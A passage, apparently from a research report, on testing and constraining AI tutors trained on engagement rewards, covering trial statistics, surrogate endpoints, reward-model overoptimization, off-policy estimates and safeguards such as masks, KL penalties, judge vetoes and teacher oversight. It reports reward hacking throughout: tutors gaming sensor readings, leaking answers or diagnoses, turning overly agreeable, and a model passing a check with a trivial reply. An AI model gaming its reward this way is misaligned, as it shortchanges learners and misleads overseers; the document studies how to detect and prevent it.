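The replay group gets the same number and kind of adaptations as the full tutor's learners, but timed for another learner. Replaying a whole sequence of actions also removes any response to the learner's own answers, so a weak pupil may get problems meant for a strong one. The full tutor would then look good compared with a bad lesson. A cleaner version replays only the engagement readings, so the tutor receives this learner's answers and another learner's readings.

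A computer should assign learners to groups at random, and whoever marks the tests should not know which group each learner was in. The analysis should include everyone assigned, so the team also needs to test people who stopped using the tutor.

The results should then give engagement and test scores side by side for every group. If both rise, the tutor may be working as intended, although the rise in engagement may not have caused the learning. If only engagement rises, the designers have no evidence that the tutor teaches better. If only test scores rise, the tutor works, but the engagement measure does little to explain why.

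### How many learners a trial needs

The number depends on the smallest effect worth finding, d, measured in standard deviations of the test score. For two groups of equal size, the usual approximation is

learners per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the effect is real. For d = 0.3, the trial needs 2 × 7.84 / 0.09, or about 175 learners per group and 700 for all four groups. The sensor may add only half as much to a tutor that already uses answers, and detecting an effect of 0.15 requires four times as many learners, about 700 per group.

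In a paired design such as NeuroChat's trial, each person tries both versions, so differences between people matter less. With 24 people, the smallest effect such a trial can reliably detect is about 2.8 / √24 = 0.57 standard deviations, or 0.6 after correcting for the small sample. The standard deviation here is that of the differences between each person's two scores. It equals the standard deviation of the scores themselves if the two scores have a correlation of 0.5.

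If a trial of this size found an average difference of zero, the 95% confidence interval would still run from about −0.42 to +0.42, so the tutor could be clearly helpful or clearly harmful. A null result is strong evidence against a useful effect only if the interval excludes every effect large enough to matter.

Small trials can also greatly exaggerate a tutor's effect. With ten learners per group, a difference has to reach 0.94 standard deviations to be significant. If the true effect is 0.3 standard deviations, the trial will detect it only about one time in ten, and every significant result in the tutor's favour will overstate the effect at least threefold.

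A pre-test that predicts final scores well lets a trial use fewer learners. If pre-test and final scores correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the pre-test removes 49% of the variance in final scores, and about 90 learners per group are enough to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations.

A trial that assigns whole classes needs more pupils than one that assigns individuals, because pupils in the same class share a teacher and a timetable. With 25 pupils in a class and 15% of the variation lying between classes, the required number is multiplied by 1 + 24 × 0.15 = 4.6. Without a pre-test, a trial that would need 175 pupils per group therefore needs 805 per group, or 33 classes. Where each pupil has a separate device, the school can usually assign individuals instead.

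### When engagement could replace the test

Few teams can run a trial with hundreds of learners and a delayed test for every new version of a tutor. If engagement could stand in for the test, they would have an answer the same day. Medical researchers face a similar problem, since a new cancer drug may take a decade to show an effect on survival. They call a quick substitute, such as tumour shrinkage, a surrogate endpoint, and have studied for decades when to trust one.

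In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal standard for surrogates. According to *Informed decision‐making*, a review of these methods, he wanted a surrogate to "yield unambiguous information about differential treatment effects on the true endpoint". His main criterion is that the surrogate captures all of the treatment's effect on the outcome. If engagement meets this criterion, then once we know a learner's engagement reading, knowing which tutor taught them should not improve our prediction of their test score.

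In a hypothetical case that fails this criterion, each learner's test score with an old tutor is 40 + 50e, where e is measured engagement. A new tutor raises engagement but spends less time on practice, so the score is 25 + 50e.

| | Old tutor | New tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Average engagement | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Average test score | 65 | 60 |
| Test score of a learner with a reading of 0.60 | 70 | 55 |

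Engagement predicts the score perfectly within each group, but the new tutor raises engagement and lowers the average score by 5 points. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) points out that even a perfect correlation between the surrogate, here engagement, and the outcome does not rule out harm. Harm is possible even when the surrogate causes better outcomes, if its effect is too small. In the example, the lost practice lowers the score by 15 points, and the 0.20 rise in engagement raises it by only 10. The new tutor would raise the average score only if each unit of engagement added more than 75 points, instead of 50.

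The paradox has caused deaths in medicine. People who have irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, and doctors used the drugs encainide and flecainide to suppress those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial gave the drugs or a placebo to patients whose irregular beats had responded to treatment. NEJM Journal Watch reports that after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. The drugs more than doubled the death rate even though they suppressed the irregular beats, which were the surrogate.

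Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk*, describe three ways in which this can happen, and engagement is open to all of them:

- The treatment also harms the outcome by another route, as when an animated story holds attention but takes time from practice.
- Something else affects both measures, as when interest in the subject leads to both attention and extra practice.
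- The treatment helps different people on each measure. A game might raise engagement among pupils who already know the material, while weaker pupils lose the explanation they needed.

Prentice's criterion is hard to apply to real data. Randomisation makes the groups comparable at the start, but engagement comes afterwards, so other causes can still affect both engagement and the score. A small trial may also miss a remaining effect of the tutor because it has too little data. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* describes the criteria as important in concept but of limited use in practice.

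A more practical approach compares results across many trials. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes whether patients who do better on the surrogate also have better outcomes from whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. In breast cancer, the answers can differ sharply. Patients whose drug treatment before surgery left no detectable tumour relapsed or died at less than half the rate of other patients (hazard ratio 0.44). Yet across 12 randomised trials with 11,955 patients, a treatment's effect on the share of patients with no detectable tumour explained only 3% of the variation in its effect on relapse or death.

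Other surrogates predict the final outcome much better. For one class of breast cancer drugs, the effect on disease-free survival explained 85% of the variation in the effect on overall survival, and using it could roughly halve the time to a result. But a surrogate can become less predictive as treatment changes. In advanced bowel cancer, the effect on time to disease progression explained 98% of the variation in an early set of trials but 46% in a later set, after more effective follow-up drugs had become available.

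Buyse and colleagues also point out that doctors act on the surrogate, for example by giving stronger treatment to patients who respond poorly. Similarly, if a dashboard shows teachers which pupils have low engagement and they give those pupils extra help, a tutor that lowers engagement may do no visible harm to test scores.

Most evidence for engagement shows only that engaged learners tend to do better. The trials described earlier can't show whether a tutor's effect on engagement predicts its effect on learning, because they used different signals, responses and tests. A company that releases many versions of one tutor could collect that evidence by testing each version against the original and recording its effects on engagement and learning.

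Such a record would also let the company estimate the risk of the paradox for a new version. Shafie Khorassani and colleagues describe a method, developed by Elliott and colleagues, that treats the two effects as jointly normal across trials. Suppose past versions raised engagement by 0.2 standard deviations on average and test scores by 0.1. Suppose also that both effects had a standard deviation of 0.2 across versions and a correlation of 0.5. If a new version raises engagement by 0.4, its expected effect on test scores is 0.1 + 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.2) = 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.17, so it has about a 12% chance of lowering scores. The version would have to raise engagement by 0.57 to bring that chance down to 5%.

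This calculation treats the averages and correlation as known, although a handful of trials would give only rough estimates. It also assumes that the new version resembles the old ones. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (2025) relaxes that assumption by estimating how likely harm would be if the link between surrogate and outcome differed somewhat from that in an earlier study. Hsiao and Parast (2026), in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, extend this approach to several earlier studies. Someone still has to judge how different the new link might be, and training can produce a tutor quite unlike its predecessors.

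### Watching for drift during training

Because training changes the tutor, a good result for one version doesn't carry over to the next. The team should save versions at regular intervals, give each to new learners and plot average engagement against the average gain on the delayed test. Invented results might look like this:

| Version | Engagement | Gain on delayed test |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 10 |
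| 1 | 0.56 | 12 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 13 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 12 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 8 |

Engagement keeps rising, but the test gain peaks at version 2, so the team should go back to that version and stop there.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, measures curves of this shape in detail for language models. The researchers needed far more judgements of quality than they could afford to buy from people, so they treated a large reward model's scores as the true measure of quality and trained smaller models to imitate them. They then optimised a language model's answers against the smaller models. The large model's score first rose and then fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

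When the researchers generated n answers and kept the one that the small model scored highest, the true score followed a simple formula:

true gain = d × (α − βd)

Here d measures how far the optimised answers have moved from the original model's. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of difference between probability distributions. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = α / 2β and disappears at twice that distance. The researchers chose the formula from results with up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted results with up to 60,000. The curve for reinforcement learning has a slightly different form but also rises and falls. Penalising movement away from the original model had much the same effect as stopping earlier, though this may depend on the training settings.

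That work left open how far a given amount of data allows training to go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence. They proved bounds of this form for a simplified model, and the formula also fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons closely. Data therefore helps very slowly. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M and raises the ceiling on the gain by about 41%. Once K exceeds roughly log M, further optimisation brings no more real improvement and may do harm. The formula describes preferences between written answers, so it can't give a tutor's stopping point, but a proxy built from a few dozen learners probably also supports only small changes to the policy.

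Two other studies from 2026 show that a model can get worse while its training reward stays high or rises. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical questions with a weak grader, its score on a separate medical benchmark peaked at step 200. By step 450 it had lost a quarter of its improvement, although the training reward was still at or near its highest. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, studied models rewarded for meeting constraints that a program can check, such as including a certain word. Across five set-ups, the average constraint score rose from 27.0 to 44.9 out of 100, while the quality of the answers fell from 4.5 to 3.0 out of 10. The constraint check alone can't reveal such a loss. For example, when asked for an explanation containing exactly five numbers, one leading model replied only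 "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and passed the check.

A tutor's curve will be much noisier than these researchers' curve, because they could score thousands of answers at each stage. With 30 learners per version, the average test gain has a standard error of 0.18 standard deviations. If five versions were equally good, the one with the highest score would still appear about 0.21 standard deviations better than average by luck. The team should therefore confirm its choice on new learners with new questions. This check also matters because choosing a version by its test scores is a mild form of optimising for the test.

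The mix of learners may also change during training, as it did in Ruan and colleagues' maths trial. The team can check whether the tutor got worse or the later learners were weaker by giving the original version of the tutor to a random share of learners throughout.

### Checking the actions and the sensor

A plot can show that engagement and learning have diverged, but not why. The tutor's logs can help explain it, so the team should use them to count how often each version took each action in each state. If animated stories rose from 10% to 45% of the tutor's choices for bored learners while retrieval practice fell, that change probably explains the higher engagement. The team should count within each state because an unchanged policy would also give more stories to a group of learners who were more easily bored.

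If a language model writes the explanations, a list of actions won't show most of what changed. Reviewers can track features such as reply length, the number of jokes and how often the tutor gives away an answer. They should also read a random sample of lessons and the lessons that earned the most reward.

Problems in early versions of a tutor deserve particular attention. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 cases in which a grader had given credit that all three independent judges rejected. In about a third, the answer met only one part of a multi-part requirement. Training increased the number of errors but hardly changed the proportions of each type. If the same is true of tutors, a trick that reviewers notice occasionally in an early version is likely to become common later.

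A second audit checks whether the rise in engagement also appears in other measures. Some learners wear another device or answer occasional questions about where their attention is, and the tutor gets neither reward nor information from these measures. If, for example, the headband's engagement score has risen by 0.4 standard deviations since training began, but the time learners spend looking at the lesson and their reports of attention haven't changed, the tutor has probably learned to raise the headband's score without making learners more attentive.

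The second measure needs to be prone to different errors from the first. Another forehead headband would pick up the same jaw tension, so agreement between the two would mean little. A full EEG cap, which allows better removal of muscle activity, or a camera that tracks gaze would be a better check. Even then, a countdown clock that makes everyone's heart race could raise several measures at once. Passing the audit makes it less likely that the tutor has raised the sensor reading without raising engagement, but only the delayed test can show whether the extra engagement helps students learn.

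### Estimating results from old records

Since every trial takes learners' time, teams often try to predict from old records how a new policy would do. Importance sampling, which reweights past lessons to match the new policy, needs no model of how people learn but can leave very few useful records. A standard measure of how many remain is the effective sample size:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

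Suppose the old tutor chose a game 5% of the time and the new policy chooses it 60% of the time. Each past game gets a weight of 0.60 / 0.05 = 12, and every other past choice gets 0.40 / 0.95 = 0.42. For a single decision, 1,000 weighted records are about as informative as 136 records collected under the new policy. For two successive decisions the equivalent is about 18 records, and for six decisions it is usually only five or six. Past records are therefore least reliable for judging a policy that training has pushed towards a once-rare action, which is also the kind of policy that most needs checking.

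The alternative is to fit a model of learners to the records and calculate what the new policy would achieve. This gives a steady number even where there are almost no data, which makes it easy to trust too much. Girard, Minn and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Learning of New Adaptive Instructional Policies using Logged Data*, compared the two approaches on records from ASSISTments, an online maths platform. Their reward was zero for a wrong answer and higher for right answers to harder problems. They considered the policy that would be ideal if their learner model were correct:

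| Estimate from the 2009 records | Existing policy | Model's ideal policy |
|---|---|---|
| From the learner model | 0.651 | 0.787 |
| From reweighted records | 0.641 | 0.537 |

The model predicted a gain of about a fifth, while the reweighted records pointed to a loss of about a sixth. The model was poorly calibrated on these data and seems to have overrated the benefit of harder problems. The existing tutor had also given nearly everyone problems in the same narrow range of difficulty, so there was little evidence about problems outside it. On three other sets of records, both approaches favoured the policies the researchers had trained. But agreement between estimates is no evidence that the reward is right, and Girard and colleagues acknowledge that their reward does not directly measure learning.

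The fractions tutor that twice failed to beat its baseline is another example. For the second trial, the researchers chose a policy that set the quickest problems first and skipped skills that the pupil seemed to have mastered. Models fitted to earlier records predicted that it would raise final scores by 0.31 to 2.23 points out of 16. In the trial of 220 pupils, the average final score was 7.97 with the new policy and 8.12 with the baseline. The problems had looked quick in the earlier records partly because pupils had met them late, after plenty of practice. They took much longer when the new policy set them first.

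Records can still help a team decide what to test. Ruan and colleagues used them to choose the fixed policy for their second maths trial, fitting candidate policies on half of the children's records and comparing them on the other half. *Off-Policy Selection for Initiating Human-Centric Experimental Design* (2024) reports a classroom experiment in which most existing methods failed to pick the best available policy from the records, but the policies they picked still led to higher learning gains than the benchmark.

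Teams can also make future records more useful by having the tutor choose at random in a small share of cases and log the probability of every choice. Later estimates will then be based on at least some evidence about actions the tutor would otherwise rarely take. Girard and colleagues recommend this kind of deliberate exploration. Limiting it to actions that teachers already consider acceptable would keep any harm to learners small.

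## Keeping the tutor aimed at learning

Designers can use tests and logs to detect that a tutor has stopped teaching, but only after learners have sat through the lessons. They can also restrict the tutor in advance. The strictest method forbids some actions. Looser methods limit how far training can change the policy, correct the reward from time to time, or let the tutor act freely until a teacher or learner steps in.

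### Limiting the topics the tutor may choose

*MC-CPO* (Olukola and Rahimi, 2026) describes a training method called mastery-conditioned constrained policy optimisation. The tutor still earns reward only for engagement, but it can teach a topic only if the learner has mastered the prerequisites, and it must keep slow progress and easy work within set limits.

The program keeps a mastery estimate between 0 and 1 for each topic. A topic is available if the estimate for every prerequisite has reached a threshold, which was 0.70 in most of the experiments. The policy then gives each available topic a the probability

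π(a | s) = exp f(s, a) / Σ exp f(s, a′)

where f is the score that a neural network gives to a topic in state s, and the sum runs over the available topics only. All other topics have a probability of zero, however high their scores. Engineers call this a *mask*.

Take three topics in which equivalent fractions require multiplication, and adding fractions requires equivalent fractions:

| Invented example | Mastery estimate | Score f | Probability without mask | Probability with mask |
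|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.85 | 0 | 14% | 33% |
| Equivalent fractions | 0.60 | 0.69 | 29% | 67% |
| Adding fractions | 0.20 | 1.39 | 57% | 0% |

Adding fractions has the highest score, perhaps because its exercises are the most entertaining, but the tutor can't choose it until the estimate for equivalent fractions reaches 0.70. The mask does nothing to stop the tutor from setting multiplication problems for the whole lesson, although the pupil already knows how to multiply. That is why the method needs limits as well. The full objective is to maximise

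E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] subject to C₂ ≤ d₂, C₃ ≤ d₃ and C₄ ≤ d₄

where r is the engagement reward at each step. C₂ is a running total of penalties for lack of progress, C₃ for undemanding activities, and C₄ for engagement without a gain in mastery. The designer sets the limits d.

During training, the program subtracts each cost from the reward at a rate λ, which it adjusts as it goes:

new λ = max(0, λ + step size × (C − d))

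If a penalised quantity is 6, its limit is 4 and the step size is 0.1, the penalty weight rises by 0.2. The weight keeps rising while the quantity is above its limit and falls when the quantity is below it. The designer chooses how much learning to require, and the program calculates the weight.

This avoids having to guess a weight for engagement, but a tutor rewarded for engagement earns nothing extra for teaching more than the required minimum. Suppose the designer of the earlier toy lesson requires at least 15 test points from its six slots. The most engaging policy that meets this requirement uses retrieval practice 80% of the time and animated stories 20%. It yields exactly 15 points on average, although retrieval practice alone would yield 18.

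The restrictions also need to apply during training, although it is simpler to train the tutor without them and block forbidden actions afterwards. Olukola and Rahimi compared the two approaches in a minimal simulation where one action earned a reward of 1 and taught nothing, and another earned 0.6 and taught something. The tutor trained without restrictions had almost stopped choosing the second action, so blocking the first left it with a reward near zero. The tutor trained with restrictions earned 0.6. In a longer simulation with five topics, the useless action had no prerequisites, so the restrictions couldn't block it. The restricted tutor still chose it 30% of the time on average, compared with 93% for the unrestricted tutor.

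*Pedagogical Safety in Educational Reinforcement Learning* (Olukola and Rahimi, 2026), a companion study, simulated 120 tutoring sessions in which encouragement was the most engaging action and taught nothing. A tutor with half its reward weight on mastery still chose encouragement in 32.6% of interactions. The most effective restriction required the last ten actions to have an average challenge of at least 0.4, on a scale from 0 for encouragement to 1 for a challenge problem. Without it, the tutor repeated a single action. However, a tutor could still meet this requirement with six rounds of encouragement and four challenge problems.

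With the restrictions, the researchers' index of reward hacking fell from 0.317 to 0.102. The index multiplies the tutor's share of the highest reward by a measure of how often it breaks the limits, so a tutor trained to obey those limits will tend to get a low score whether or not it teaches more. A limit on challenge also doesn't ensure that the challenge is useful. Tripathi and Kapralos note that the automatic difficulty systems developed for commercial games in the 1990s and 2000s served engagement more than learning, because they adjusted difficulty without diagnosing what players misunderstood.

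### Checking the MC-CPO results

Olukola and Rahimi looked for engagement without learning in the records of two online maths platforms. On Junyi Academy, a Taiwanese platform, 90,485 of the 340,988 interactions they analysed (26.5%) were correct answers without a recorded gain in mastery. In XES3G5M, a dataset from a Chinese platform, 3.1% of the 199,605 interactions fit this pattern. They conclude that the pattern behind reward hacking is common in real tutoring systems.

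But ordinary practice produces the same pattern. If a platform raises a pupil's level after four right answers in a row, the first three will count as engagement without learning, even though the pupil needed them to reach the new level. Reviewing a topic the pupil has mastered can prevent forgetting, but it may not raise the pupil's level either. Nothing in the paper suggests that either platform trained a policy on engagement, so the records can't show whether such training makes the problem worse.

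The two percentages also measure different things. Junyi Academy records its own upgrades, but XES3G5M does not, so the researchers calculated mastery from the pupils' answers, using an average that moves 8% of the way towards each new result. A right answer therefore raises mastery almost by definition, and the 3.1% hardly measures learning.

The main results are gains in mastery of 18.3% on Junyi Academy and 54.0% on XES3G5M compared with tutors without the limits. No new pupils took part. The researchers simulated lessons from the records and measured the rise in estimated mastery. They also applied the prerequisite mask to the comparison tutors in the final evaluation, so the gains probably come from the limits rather than the mask.

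Some of the published figures are hard to explain. The unrestricted tutor's reward and costs on XES3G5M are the same, after rounding, as those in a purely simulated environment with a different number of topics. Either the real data hardly affected the simulation, or the same runs appear twice. A third tutor, which was penalised for engagement without learning, performed identically to the unrestricted one. Those penalties should have cancelled about four fifths of its reward, according to the paper's figures for the simulated environment. The paper's claim that limits work where penalties fail therefore needs to be tested again.

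The limits were also lenient. A cost met its limit if it was at most 99% of the unrestricted tutor's cost (a target of 90%, plus a tolerance of a tenth of that target). Even so, none of MC-CPO's ten training runs on Junyi Academy met all three limits, and only two of ten on XES3G5M did. On Junyi Academy, the cost for lack of progress rose slightly, from 0.674 to 0.707.

The mask, the progress limit and the reported gain in mastery all depend on the mastery estimate. If it is too high, the mask opens topics too early, the tutor appears to meet the progress limit, and the reported gain goes up. Of the two knowledge-tracing settings compared earlier, only one would open the next topic after a single right answer. Adding random noise to the estimates hardly changed MC-CPO's results, but this doesn't test the effect of a constant overestimate, which wouldn't cancel out over a lesson as random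 errors tend to. Olukola and Rahimi also point out a disadvantage for slower learners, who would have fewer topics to choose from for longer.

A simpler design has evidence from real children behind it. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2013) describes a tutor that teaches 7- and 8-year-olds to break numbers into parts by handling money. Experts limit which exercises the bandit algorithm may explore at first. The reward is the share of right answers in the later half of a pupil's recent attempts minus the share in the earlier half. If a pupil improves from one right answer in four to three in four, the reward is 0.5. If the pupil was already getting everything right, the reward is zero, so the tutor gains nothing by repeating easy work. A later version, in *Prerequisite Structure Discovery in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2024), also removes exercises that a pupil gets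 right too often.

Clément, Sauzéon and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of tutor in a randomised field trial with 265 children, reported in *Improved Performances and Motivation in Intelligent Tutoring Systems*. Children who used the tutor learned more than those given a hand-designed sequence of exercises. The trial can't separate the effect of the experts' limits from that of the reward, but it did test the combination on real pupils. Nobody has yet tested MC-CPO on real pupils.

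### Forbidding replies that give away the answer

Masking only works if the tutor picks from a list of actions, and a language model that writes its own replies has no such list. Designers have to judge the replies instead, usually with a second language model.

*ClinTutor-R1* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tutor of the same name that leads groups of medical students through simulated ward rounds, and reports two failures in early experiments. When the reward depended on whether the group reached the correct diagnosis, the tutor learned to reveal the diagnosis early. The group succeeded more often, but the students no longer had to examine the evidence. When the reward emphasised friendliness, the tutor became too agreeable and sometimes failed to correct dangerous suggestions.

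To fix this, the researchers replaced the general reward with a checklist, and a judge model scores each reply against most of it. The tutor earns points for asking the group an open question instead of giving an answer, for analysing each student's reasoning accurately, and for being medically sound. If a reply is unsafe, factually wrong or badly formatted, a veto replaces its score with −15. The veto applied to 8–12% of replies early in training and to fewer than 2% later. A version trained without the veto scored 6.92 out of 10 for medical professionalism and safety, instead of 8.26, but its score for teaching strategy hardly differed (8.30 and 8.33).

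But the veto doesn't cover revealing the diagnosis. A reply that reveals it loses points for not asking a question but can still earn points for everything else. The paper's account of the problem doesn't include how often the tutor revealed diagnoses before or after the repair. Two hundred medical students rated the final tutor slightly higher than OpenAI's o3 model (8.61 against 8.42 out of 10), but the study did not measure what they learned. He and colleagues say longer trials are needed to find out.

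Researchers at the Technical University of Munich are also concerned about overly agreeable tutors. Their paper, *Why AI Tutors Need Corrective Courage*, recommends rewarding feedback that is kind but correct, especially when a learner cites an authority or asks for reassurance. It recommends reporting failures separately for each type of pressure, since a single overall score could hide them.

The tendency of tutors to give answers is easiest to see in mathematics. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained a tutor on conversations with a simulated student. The reward was the share of the student's later attempts that solved the problem, minus a penalty λ if a judge found that the tutor had leaked the solution or been unhelpful.

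| Penalty λ | Rise in solve rate, percentage points | Conversations that leaked the solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Suppose students solve a problem 100% of the time when the tutor gives the answer and 40% of the time when it guides them well. If λ, the penalty for giving the answer, is 0.5, the reward is 0.5 for giving the answer and 0.4 for guidance, so the tutor gives the answer. Raising λ to 0.75 lowers the reward for giving the answer to 0.25, below the reward for guidance. The tutor generally gave away answers less often as the penalty rose, but the decline wasn't steady, so a designer can't count on a slightly larger penalty to reduce leaks.

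In that experiment, the student retried the same problem with the whole conversation still visible, so a leaked solution helped enormously. In *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026), the simulated student instead gets a similar problem with new numbers or a new story, and sees only its own messages from the conversation. The tutor, called Eduardo, can therefore improve the student's result only through what it leads the student to write.

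This removed the reward for giving solutions away, but in an experiment with the smallest version of Eduardo, the tutor still gave away the solution in 61% of conversations. Adding a rule that replaced the reward with a penalty whenever the tutor made a false statement or leaked the solution cut this to 31%. The simulated student's gain was almost the same without the rule (0.23) as with it (0.25), because this student improved about as much by copying a solution as by working one out. A test of learning therefore couldn't have replaced the rule. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences between them mean little.

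How often a tutor is found to break the rule also depends on the judge that applies it. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues found that their model leaked solutions in 29.3% of conversations before training. Macina and colleagues tested the same untrained model and got 93%, but their judge also counts it as a leak if the tutor leaves the student only a trivial step, and their conversations were set up differently. A school that forbids a tutor to "give away the answer" has to define that phrase before it can interpret a measured leak rate.

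### Staying close to a policy that teachers approve

Instead of forbidding actions, designers can make it costly for the tutor to move away from a policy that teachers already trust. The usual objective is to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the trusted policy, KL is the measure of difference between policies introduced earlier, and β sets the strength of the penalty. For a single choice, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to

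π₀(a) × exp(r(a) / β)

The toy lesson can show the effect. Suppose a teacher normally uses retrieval practice for 60% of the slots, worked examples for 30% and stories for 10%, and the tutor earns reward only for engagement:

| Policy | Retrieval practice | Worked example | Story | Test points from six slots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's own | 60% | 30% | 10% | 14.7 |
| β = 0.5 | 51% | 31% | 17% | 13.5 |
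| β = 0.1 | 13% | 17% | 70% | 6.5 |
| No penalty | 0% | 0% | 100% | 3.0 |

A strong penalty limits the damage, but engagement is still a poor reward, so the best policy in the table is the one with no training. The penalty would also make the tutor slower to adopt anything it discovered that was better than the teacher's usual lesson. An activity that the teacher never uses keeps a probability of zero, whether it would be helpful or harmful.

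Small changes in a tutor's choices can add up over a longer lesson. If the tutor becomes slightly more likely to choose an easy problem at every step, the pupil may never meet a hard one. Laidlaw and colleagues, who proved the limit on harm from correlated proxies, therefore penalised changes in the situations a policy reaches as well as in its individual actions. In their simulations, this prevented reward hacking better than the usual penalty on actions. Applying their method to a tutor would mean comparing the mix of problems, hints and learner states over whole lessons.

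In ClinTutor-R1, He and colleagues use the usual penalty, with β at 0.01, to keep the tutor near a version trained on example dialogues, and they run only 150 steps of reinforcement learning. They report no version trained without the penalty, so its contribution is unknown. Stopping training early, at a point chosen from delayed tests of saved versions, has a similar effect to the penalty.

Designers can also penalise rewards that are uncertain. They train several models to predict learning, each on a different sample of learners, and use

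cautious reward = average prediction − k × standard deviation of the predictions

Suppose three models predict that a worked example will add 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1 test points, and that a new quiz game will add 0.5, 2.5 and 4.5. The game has the higher average, 2.5 against 2.0. But with k at 1, the game's cautious reward is 0.5, compared with 1.9 for the worked example, so the tutor keeps using the worked example until it has better evidence about the game. This caution may make the tutor avoid useful activities simply because few learners have tried them.

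This method detects disagreement between models but not an error they share, such as mistaking a tense jaw for attention. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used a strict version that applied the penalty if any judge objected. But all the judgements came from one language model with two sets of instructions, so they could easily contain the same mistakes. In *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey of training methods for language models, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe pooling several reward models for the same purpose. They also warn that each extra term in a reward gives the program something new to exploit.

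### Correcting the reward with delayed tests

Designers can't tell from these restrictions whether a quick signal still predicts learning. To find out, they can regularly give a delayed test to a random sample of learners and use the results to correct the reward.

Suppose a formula predicts each learner's delayed gain from quick signals such as engagement and quiz answers. The team applies it to everyone, then measures its average error in the tested sample:

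estimated gain = average prediction for all learners + average of (actual gain − predicted gain) in the sample

In an invented example, 4,000 learners use each of two versions of a tutor, and one in ten takes the delayed test:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Average predicted gain | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Average error in the sample | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| Estimated gain | 5.0 | 4.0 |

The new version scores higher on the quick signals but lower on the corrected estimate. If individual predictions are typically wrong by 5 points, the standard error of each correction is 5 / √400 = 0.25 points, so the one-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance. With only 25 tested learners per version, each standard error would be 1 point, and the team couldn't tell which version was better.

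The team then refits the formula and uses it as the reward for the next round of training. The formula should include the activity as well as the readings, or it may favour engaging activities that teach little. The team also needs to fit it using results from activities that the tutor chose partly at random. Otherwise, if the tutor offered games mainly to struggling pupils, the formula would score games too low because the pupils who played them were already struggling.

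Updating a reward in this way is an established idea. Yang, Jiang and colleagues describe updating the reward model together with the policy, so that it keeps up with the new kinds of answers that training produces. This is harder for a tutor because evidence of learning arrives late. If the test comes two weeks after the lesson, the team should allow only small changes to the policy during those two weeks.

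The tests take up learners' time, and recalling material for a test strengthens memory of it, so testing can change what it measures. The team should therefore test a new sample of pupils each time. It should also follow up pupils who miss the test. Even with results from every pupil in the sample, the team can't detect harm to anything the test leaves out, such as interest in the subject.

Eduardo shows that a quick test alone can miss the value of withdrawing support. As training went on, the largest version of the tutor asked students to justify their reasoning more often, from 9.0% of its moves to 21.8%, but it stopped assigning independent work entirely. The benefits of withdrawing support appear over several problems, and the reward covered a conversation about only one. A test after several lessons could reward the tutor for withdrawing help, but real learners would have to take it,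 because the simulated student is a language model that can't change between conversations and so can't retain or forget a skill.

Better simulated students might reduce the number of tests needed with real students. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on the pooled records of many learners, then adapted a separate copy to each of 60 individuals in chess, English writing and mathematics. In chess, the simulators predicted a player's move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 playing the part of the student. After reading a tutor's advice, the simulators gave the corrected move 91% of the time, compared with 72% for GPT-5.4. Expert players preferred a chess tutor trained with one of these simulators to one trained with GPT-5.4 as the student.

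These experts rated the tutor's advice, not what anyone learned from it. The 91% measures how often a simulator reaches the right move after advice, rather than how often the real player would have done so. A simulator that always accepts correction would get a perfect score, but a tutor trained on it would get no practice at responding when a first explanation fails. Neither measure covers what a learner remembers a week later, so delayed tests would still be necessary.

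### Giving teachers and learners control

The least restrictive safeguard lets the tutor act but gives people the authority to change its goals or stop it. A teacher can set this week's topics, rule out an activity and override a choice during the lesson. Teachers can recognise problems that no sensor or score captures, such as a sarcastic reply or a pupil who is upset about something at home. They are less likely to notice a gradual change over hundreds of lessons, and they can't tell what pupils will have forgotten by next month.

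A teacher in an ordinary classroom doesn't have time to check every decision an AI tutor makes. If each of 25 pupils gets a new action every two minutes, the teacher faces 750 decisions an hour, and reviewing them at five seconds each would take just over an hour. Teachers can check every message when they supervise only a few pupils, as the British trial of LearnLM showed. Human tutors in that trial approved about 76% of the model's messages with few or no changes. In a full class, the system could require approval only for new or rare actions, and the teacher could review a random sample of the rest.

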